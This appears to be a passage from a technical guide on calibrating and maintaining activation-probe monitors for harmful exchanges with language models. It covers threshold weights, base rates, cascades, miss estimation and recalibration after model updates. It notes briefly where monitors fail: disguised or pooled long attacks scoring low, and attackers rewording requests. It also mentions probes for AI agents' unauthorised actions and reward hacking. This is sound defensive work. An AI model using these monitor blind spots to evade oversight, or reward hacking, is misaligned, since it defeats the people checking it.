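These weights apply to rates, not to individual exchanges, so the tenfold weight on the false positive rate doesn't make one false alarm ten times worse than one miss. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 9,999 false alarms, while raising recall by ten points catches ten more harmful exchanges. The formula weights these two changes equally, so a threshold chosen with it can add up to about 1,000 false alarms for each extra harmful exchange caught. If one exchange in 100 were harmful, that limit would be only about ten. Using the same weights on a service with a different base rate therefore means making a different judgement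 about how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

The next table compares four possible thresholds for an invented probe, on a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones.

| False positive rate | Recall | Weighted error | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.36% | 9,999 | 95 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 1.18% | 3,000 | 90 |
| 0.05% | 75% | 2.32% | 500 | 75 |
| 0.01% | 55% | 4.10% | 100 | 55 |

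The weighted rule picks the second row, but it doesn't limit the number of alarms. A team that can handle only 500 false alarms has to use the third row, and catches 15 fewer harmful exchanges. The probe selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests in the test set, which would be about 7,000 flags per million such requests.

Kramár and colleagues don't seem to have used their stated weights to calculate the published test errors. With weights of 50, 5 and 2, the linear probe that averages all tokens would have a weighted error of 12.3%, but they report 6.18%. Changing the weight for misses from 5 to 2 reproduces this figure and closely matches all the others in their main results. The published rates don't show which weight they used to set the thresholds. If it was 2, the rule would accept about 400 false alarms for each extra catch in the example above, instead of 1,000.

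The weight used in the weighted error affects how the probes rank. With a weight of 2, the probe that averages all tokens has a lower error than the one that takes the highest moving average (6.18% against 8.63%), but with a weight of 5 its error is higher (12.3% against 8.5%). Publishing recall at a stated false positive rate alongside the weighted error lets readers apply their own weights.

### What 43% recall means outside a balanced test

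McKenzie and colleagues report that their best probe has 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate on test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes. With that balance, almost 98% of the probe's flags would be correct. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the same rates would give 43 correct flags and 9,999 false ones in a million conversations, so about 0.4% of flags would be correct.

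The true figure for a high-stakes monitor is probably somewhere between these two. McKenzie and colleagues count ordinary requests for medical or investment advice as high-stakes. If such requests make up 1% of traffic, about 30% of the flags would be correct.

Their test data also leave out hard cases that a live monitor has to score. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation and its confidence in that rating, and the researchers dropped conversations with middling stakes or low confidence, which a probe would be most likely to misjudge. One of the six test sets, a collection of medical dialogues, has only 43 low-stakes conversations. A 1% false positive rate there allows no false alarms, so one unusual low-stakes conversation could determine the recall.

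McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. They found much better recall at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. They suggest using probes as a first filter whose flags only trigger further analysis.

They also show how much labelled deployment data can help. Adding 32 conversations from the target datasets to the synthetic training data noticeably improved the average AUROC, and with more, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, half of the added conversations were high-stakes. If one live exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a team would have to read about 160,000 randomly chosen exchanges to find 16 harmful ones. In practice, most of a team's harmful examples will come from its monitor's flags, and these are of little use for training a new probe to catch what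 the old one misses.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second classifier

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two thresholds:

- At or below the lower threshold, the exchange passes.
- At or above the upper threshold, the monitor flags it.
- Between them, a language model reads the text and decides.

Moving the two thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model. Kramár and colleagues first describe a band centered on the probe's ordinary threshold, but they prefer to choose the upper and lower thresholds separately. The best band may not be symmetric, because false alarms and misses have different weights.

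Error was lowest when the selected probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower than with the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). A cascade that used Flash less often could still have a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost.

For the combination to beat both the probe and Flash alone, the probe has to be more reliable on inputs with extreme scores, and Flash more reliable on those in between. Passing more cases to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse, presumably because Flash was overruling the probe where the probe was usually right. Flash also gave better results than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates left out Pro's reasoning tokens.

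The error bars on these results are wide and overlap for most settings, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking the methods. They drew the cost curve by varying the thresholds and plotting the test error, which they consider harmless because only one parameter varies. But the lowest point on the curve is the best of many tries on the test data, so the error there would probably be slightly higher on new data. Also, 8% of the cases may not amount to 8% of Flash's cost, because the uncertain cases could be longer or shorter than average.

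McKenzie and colleagues' cascade also combined a probe with a language model. It sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to the language model and averaged the two classifiers' scores. The cascade beat either classifier alone with the same amount of compute, even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

That selection rule works because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000, the median exchange is an ordinary harmless one. The same rule would send recipes and homework to the language model and leave the harmful exchanges, which should score near the top, to the probe. A live cascade needs to send the language model the exchanges that score closest to the alarm threshold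 instead, or every exchange with a high score.

A cascade in which the probe passes every high-scoring exchange to a second classifier uses a single, low threshold. Suppose the probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges at a 5% false positive rate, and the second classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives. In a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the probe passes on 95 harmful exchanges and 49,995 harmless ones, and the cascade catches about 86 of the harmful ones. Even a perfect second classifier would not catch the five that the probe missed, because it never receives them.

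The number of false alarms depends on how often the second classifier wrongly flags the harmless exchanges it receives from the probe. If it flags 0.5% of them, the cascade raises about 250 false alarms; if it flags 5%, the cascade raises about 2,500. The probe passes on the harmless exchanges that look most harmful, and a classifier can flag these far more often than ordinary ones. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests and 14% of short hard negatives. A team should therefore measure the second classifier on a sample of exchanges that the probe has passed on, not on ordinary traffic.

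### Running the probe silently

Before letting a probe block anything, the team can run it silently, with existing safeguards still on. The probe scores live traffic and records what it would have flagged, but takes no action. This shows how many alarms to expect and, once people have read the flagged exchanges, how many are correct. It also preserves the rest of each conversation, so reviewers don't have to guess what the model would have written after a probe blocked its answer halfway through.

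A silent test can overestimate how well the monitor detects attacks, because attackers get no feedback from a monitor that never blocks them. Once the monitor starts blocking, some will reword their requests until one gets through.

Silent running also lets a team compare read layers on real traffic without knowing how many harmful exchanges it contains. The team runs a probe at each of two layers, sets both thresholds to produce the same number of flags, and reviews everything that either probe flagged. The total number of harmful exchanges is the same for both probes, so the ratio of their confirmed catches equals the ratio of their recalls.

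In a hypothetical case, the probe at layer 16 catches 60 harmful exchanges and the one at layer 28 catches 48. Layer 16 then has 1.25 times the recall, whether the traffic contains 70 harmful exchanges or 700. Both probes catch 42 of the same exchanges, so the comparison depends on the 18 that only layer 16 catches and the six that only layer 28 catches. If the layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Reviewers shouldn't know which probe flagged an exchange, because that could influence their labels.

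### Estimating misses from a random sample

Comparing probes can't show what both of them miss. For that, someone has to read exchanges that no probe flagged.

OpenAI does something similar, but *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says its monitoring system targets misbehaviour by the company's own models, such as unauthorised actions by AI agents, rather than users who ask for harmful help. Activation probes do the first screening. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this screening for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

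Suppose that a team monitoring for harmful content also reviews 5% of unflagged exchanges. Its probe has caught 60 harmful exchanges in a million, and reviewers find two more in the sample. Each find stands for 20 exchanges, so the estimates are

missed = 2 / 0.05 = 40

recall = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two finds. The 95% confidence interval for the expected count is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 0.05 gives between 5 and 144 missed exchanges, so recall could be anywhere from about 29% to 93%.

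Even if no missed exchanges were found, the probe's recall could be as low as 50%. Finding none is consistent with an expected count of up to about three (a one-sided 95% limit), which corresponds to 60 missed exchanges in total.

Reviewing more exchanges narrows the range slowly. If the team reviewed 20% of unflagged exchanges and found eight harmful ones, the recall estimate would still be 60%, with a range from about 43% to 78%. Combining ten weeks of 5% samples, with 600 harmful exchanges caught by the probe and 20 more found in review, would give a range from about 49% to 71%. But this would be an average, and recall may have changed during those weeks.

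### When the reviewers make mistakes

The sample contains so few harmful exchanges that even a very accurate reviewer's mistakes can ruin the estimate. The probe flagged 10,059 of the million exchanges, so a 5% sample of the rest contains about 49,500. If the reviewer wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, about 49 harmless exchanges are counted along with the two harmful ones. The team would then estimate that the probe missed about 1,020 harmful exchanges and that its recall is below 6%, when its true recall is 60%.

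Subtracting the expected number of errors doesn't solve this. If the reviewer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.12%, the expected number of false finds would range from 40 to 59, and that uncertainty would be far larger than the number of real finds. It would be better for experts to review all 51 finds again without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. This takes little time and should remove most of the obvious mistakes. It won't settle ambiguous exchanges, so the team needs a written definition of "harmful" before it begins.

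Reviewers also overlook some harmful exchanges. If they recognise only 80% of them, finding two implies about 2.5 in the sample and 50 missed by the probe in all. Mixing known harmful exchanges into the reviewers' work, without telling them which, gives an estimate of the share they recognise.

Reading 49,500 exchanges at one minute each would take a person 825 hours, so a language model usually has to do the first review. If a disguised attack gets past both the probe and the reviewing model, the team will count it as harmless, and the estimated recall will be too high.

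### Other ways to find misses

Sampling by score band lets a team review a larger share of the unflagged exchanges that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, the team still reviews about 49,500 exchanges in total.

| Score band | Unflagged exchanges | Missed harmful exchanges | Exchanges reviewed | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 24 | 6,000 | 14.4 |
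| Middle | 90,000 | 10 | 13,500 | 1.5 |
| Lowest | 890,000 | 6 | 30,000 | 0.2 |

To estimate the total number of missed exchanges, the team divides the number found in each band by the share of that band it reviewed, then adds up the results. The standard error is about 16 missed exchanges, compared with 28 for a plain 5% sample. The reviewers also get about 16 real examples to learn from instead of two.

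This works only if misses tend to score just below the threshold. If the probe gives a disguised attack a very low score, the attack falls in the lowest band, where each miss that reviewers find represents about 30 exchanges in the estimate. If all 40 misses were there, the standard error would rise to about 34, worse than for the plain sample. Pooling can also put attacks in the lowest band, since a long attack can get almost the same average score as a harmless document. Some of the reviewing should therefore always go to that band, even if reviewers find no misses there for months.

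A second detector offers another estimate, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. If the probe catches n₁ harmful exchanges, the second detector catches n₂ and both catch m of the same ones, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If the probe catches 60 harmful exchanges, the other detector catches 50, and both catch 30 of the same ones, the estimated total is 100 and the probe's recall is 60%. The recall is also 60% when calculated directly from the overlap, since the probe caught 30 of the 50 harmful exchanges that the other detector found.

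The calculation is valid only if the detectors' successes are independent, which they rarely are, because obvious attacks are easy for both. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges are obvious and 50 are disguised. The probe catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the disguised ones, while the second detector catches 80% and 20%. The probe still catches 60 exchanges and the second detector 50, but 39 of these are now caught by both. The estimated total falls to 77, so the probe's recall appears to be 78% when it is actually 60%.

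A probe at another layer is a poor second detector because it has usually learned the same shortcuts from the same training examples. A text classifier with different training data is better, though it won't be fully independent either. If both detectors are likely to catch the same easy attacks, the result is better treated as an upper limit on recall.

Reports from users and outside researchers can reveal kinds of misses that the team didn't think to look for. Someone who receives a phishing email written with the model may complain about it, but people who get dangerous instructions from the model have no reason to report themselves. Reports can therefore show that the monitor misses some harmful content, but not how much. The number of reports may also fall only because reporting has become harder.

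Planted test cases are harmful exchanges that the team sends through the live system from marked accounts, with the answers blocked from reaching anyone else. If the monitor flags 170 of 200, its recall on these cases is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 90%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from random sampling, and the test covers the whole system. For example, it would expose a probe that reads the wrong layer because of an off-by-one error, or a chat format that has changed and no longer matches the training data.

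Planted cases measure recall only on attacks the team already knows about. They can also become a less reliable test if the team uses them to improve the probe. New cases from people who haven't seen the training data are more informative. The team should keep these cases out of its counts of live harmful exchanges.

These methods are most useful when they disagree. If recall is 85% on planted cases but only 30% when estimated from a random sample, the planted cases probably don't resemble real attacks. If reviewers find nothing in the random sample but outside researchers keep reporting successful attacks, the reviewers may be missing them too, or the attacks may be too rare to appear in the sample.

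### Comparing published figures

A published detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the probe was meant to detect and how its misses were counted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company says these probes allow efficient, real-time detection at scale. Like OpenAI's probes, they monitor the model's own behavior, so a high detection rate for either would not show how well a similar probe detects users with harmful aims.

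The monitors for harmful requests aren't directly comparable either. Kramár and colleagues' error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. Anthropic's figures for its production system come from red-teamers, who try much harder than most users and whose attempts are easier to count.

A news report could use any of several very different numbers as the "success rate" of a single monitor. The invented probe at the start of this section has 95% recall on held-out data, 60% recall in live traffic and 99% accuracy, but only 0.6% of its flags are correct.

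The unit used to report a false positive rate also matters, because false alarms add up over an AI agent's steps as they do over the windows of a long conversation. If a task takes 200 independent steps, a false positive rate of 0.1% per step is about 18% per task, so two companies with equally good monitors could report 0.1% and 18%.

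## Repeating the selection when the model or the traffic changes

A probe's weights, w, define a direction in the activation space of one version of one model. If a developer trains that model further, the same conversation produces a slightly different activation vector, h + d instead of h, and the probe's score changes by w·d.

If w·d is the same for every conversation, the probe's ranking of conversations and its AUROC don't change, but higher scores push more harmless conversations over the threshold. If the update moves harmful and harmless activations differently, the direction that separates them can turn away from w, which makes the ranking worse too. The best layer to read may also change, because an update can alter some layers more than others.

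### How well old probes rank conversations after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes on them. The study covered four kinds of probe, six read layers and twelve updates, for 2,520 comparisons. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

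| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, 36% of the harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 points. The recall figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC at most layers, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers, so reading from a middle layer did not protect the probes.

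The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. Duan retrained probes on the new activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth even made fewer errors on the further-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

Old probes did much better in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained harmful-request probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The difference-of-means direction turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from a separate benchmark.

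If the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal size, turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies the gap between their average scores by cos θ. A turn of 30° multiplies the gap by 0.87, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

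It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Duan's probes read a single token at the end of the prompt and Tsatsos's probes average the last eight tokens, but the studies also differ in their models, data and training. A third study, by Shire and Kim, averaged over more of the prompt and found a median AUROC loss of only 0.009 after LoRA updates. They can't explain why their results differ from Duan's either.

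### When the threshold fails but the ranking doesn't

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also tested whether a probe's threshold still works after the model is updated. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a publicly released successor, and measured the false positive rate again. In the worst case, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. An update from one Mistral chat model to the next cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by only 0.004.

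Live monitors usually move from one chat model to another. In nine tests, mostly of such moves, the false positive rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. In nine other tests, mostly of moves from a base model to a chat model, the rate at least doubled in eight. The two groups also used different data and input formats, so the kind of move may not explain the difference.

To recalibrate the probe after a model update, the team runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the value that 1% of their scores exceed. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false positive rate ended up between 0.98% and 1.02%. Recall did not always recover fully. In the worst Mistral case, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after recalibration.

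Duan recommends another repair that needs no labels, which is to learn a map from the new activations to the old ones and keep the old probe. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried one such map, it left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so the threshold needs checking after this repair too.

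### Moving a probe between models with anchor examples

An ordinary probe trained on one model doesn't work on an unrelated one, even if their vectors have the same length, because each model arranges its coordinates differently. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance.

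Their solution is to describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

1. Run the same k anchor texts through both models and save the activations.
2. For each new conversation, compute the angle between its activation g and each anchor's activation a(i) in the same model, which is arccos[g·a(i) / (|g| |a(i)|)].
3. Train a probe on these k angles in the first model.
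4. Compute the same k angles in the second model and apply the probe unchanged.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why this can work. Suppose the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and a conversation is at (0.87, 0.50), which is 30° and 60° from them. If the second model rotates everything by 90°, the conversation moves to (−0.50, 0.87), and an ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) would score it −0.50 instead of 0.87. But the anchors rotate too, so the angles are still 30° and 60°. Real models don't differ by an exact rotation, so the method has to be tested.

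The main version joins the vectors from all layers before measuring the angles, so neither model needs a chosen read layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications. That is roughly 19,000 times as many as a single-layer linear probe needs, but only about 1% of the model's own computation.

For their safety tests, Bakker and Louizos had six models answer prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the answers safe or unsafe. The table gives AUROC.

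| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Anchors did not help with unfamiliar data. When the researchers kept the model but switched datasets, anchored probes averaged an AUROC of 0.779 and ordinary ones 0.783. When they changed both the model and the dataset, AUROC was 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but 0.651 in the other direction, possibly because the real conversations in Toxic-chat lie farther from the BeaverTails anchors, which come from a curated dataset.

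Results on newer model families were also uneven. BeaverTails probes scored 0.792 on OLMo-3-7B but 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B. These estimates are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe. Bakker and Louizos also note that recall at a 10% false positive rate fell more than AUROC did when probes moved between models.

Anchored probes degraded less than ordinary ones when the same model was fine-tuned or quantised. Shire and Kim cite average AUROC losses of 5.1 to 9.7 points for the ordinary probes after LoRA. An anchored probe could therefore be a useful stopgap when a new model arrives before the team has labelled data for it. A team that already has suitable labelled conversations can run them through the new model and train a new probe, which will probably work better.

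### Finding out why the alarm rate changed

The share of traffic that a monitor flags is

πr + (1 − π)f

where π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. A new model can change r and f, and so can different users. A different mix of harm changes π, and it can also change r if the new kinds of harm are easier or harder to detect.

To tell these causes apart, the team needs a fixed reference set of harmful and harmless conversations, stored with their original scores. If the probe reads answers, the set should include the old answers, because a new model would write different ones. The team scores the set on both the old and the new model. If the old model no longer reproduces its stored scores, the software or chat format has changed. If the old model does reproduce them, any difference between the two models' scores comes from the update.

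Suppose a monitor normally raises 575 flags per million exchanges, 75 of them correct, and the number of flags doubles to 1,150. If the scores on the reference set haven't changed, a change in the traffic probably caused the increase. Reviewing a sample of flagged exchanges then shows whether the extra flags are correct.

| Cause | False positive rate on the reference set | Correct flags | False alarms |
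|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Rises from 0.05% to 0.11% | 75 | 1,075 |
| Different users | Stays at 0.05% | 75 | 1,075 |
| More harmful requests | Stays at 0.05% | 650 | 500 |

Several causes can occur together. If the old model is still available, scoring samples of old and new traffic on both versions of the model separates the effect of the model change from that of the traffic change. Results on the harmful reference conversations need to be reported separately, because a large fall in recall barely changes the number of flags.

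A false positive rate as low as 0.05% can't be measured by counting false positives in a small reference set. Shire and Kim instead estimated the change in the rate from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, assuming the scores were normally distributed. Their method detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly found no such change in 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of the changes. They used a 1% threshold, and the normal approximation may be less accurate at 0.05%.

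Resetting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic is risky when the share of harmful requests has changed. If that share rises, more requests get high scores, and keeping the share of flagged traffic constant pushes the threshold up. When Shire and Kim simulated a rise in the harmful share from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 20% and 23% in seven of nine tests. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts gave a recall of at least 35% in all nine.

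### When to refit, repeat the sweep or collect labels

The team should check the threshold after every model update, even if AUROC looks unchanged. If recall on the harmful reference conversations is still too low after the threshold is reset, the team should refit the probe and set a new threshold for it. Labels for requests and stored answers remain valid, but refusal labels don't, because the new model may decline different requests.

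A full layer sweep is necessary when the new model has a different architecture, or when refitting the probe at the old layer doesn't restore recall on sources left out of training. It is also sensible after any major update, because the team has to run the new model over its labelled data to refit the probe anyway, and saving other layers' activations adds little computation.

If the new sweep selects a different layer, that doesn't prove the best layer has moved. In Tsatsos's study, the selected layer on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were held out, even though the model didn't change. The team can keep the old layer if its score is within one standard error of the new best score.

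Labeling new examples is more useful than refitting when scores on the reference set are stable but recall in live traffic has fallen. Refitting on the same examples would mostly reproduce the old probe. The team needs examples of whatever is new in the traffic, such as another language or a new way of disguising requests. If the definition of "harmful" has changed, the team also has to relabel the old data.

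### Why the probe's own flags are not enough

Flagged exchanges are convenient training data because reviewers have already read them, but they include none of the harmful exchanges that the old probe missed. If the team also treats everything unflagged as harmless, it labels those misses as harmless and trains the new probe to miss them too.

Testing on flagged exchanges can also make a better probe look worse. For example, if the old probe catches 60 of 100 harmful exchanges, and a new one catches 57 of those 60 and 25 of the other 40, the new probe has 82% recall and the old one 60%. But on a test set built from the old probe's flags, the old probe has 100% recall and the new one 95%. A layer sweep on the same data would favour layers whose probes miss the same harmful exchanges as the old probe.

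The training set therefore needs harmful examples from other sources, such as random samples of unflagged traffic, user reports, outside testers and a classifier that reads the text. The team should record how it found each example and report recall separately for those the old probe missed. If a random sample contains only a few misses, people can write variations on some of them for training and keep the rest for testing.

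### The record a reviewer should ask for

| Entry | What it should contain | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Label definition | The rule for labelling requests, answers or both | The probe detects refusals or sensitive topics instead of harm |
| Sources | Each dataset's size, share of harmful examples and hard negatives | The probe recognises datasets by their style |
| Selection rule | The rule, when the team wrote it, and every option it tried | The reported score is the luckiest of many |
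| Layer curve | Scores and standard errors at every layer tested | The chosen layer is no better than its neighbours |
| Left-out results | Recall and false positive rate for each source | A good average conceals a source on which the probe fails |
| Threshold data | The number, origin, length and date of the harmless examples | The false positive rate applies only to short or easy inputs |
| Live recall | The estimate, its 95% interval and how the team looked for misses | The estimate rests on a few finds, or counts only known attacks |
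| Date of last check | The date, model version and chat format | The threshold was set for a model no longer in use |

The description of the sources should include how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. Balani and Panda cite a result by Schwarz in which a class-means probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless examples came from separate sources. The AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form.

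The date should be when the whole monitor was checked on the model now in use. A recent AUROC test isn't enough, since the Mistral update that raised the false positive rate to 15% would have passed that test.
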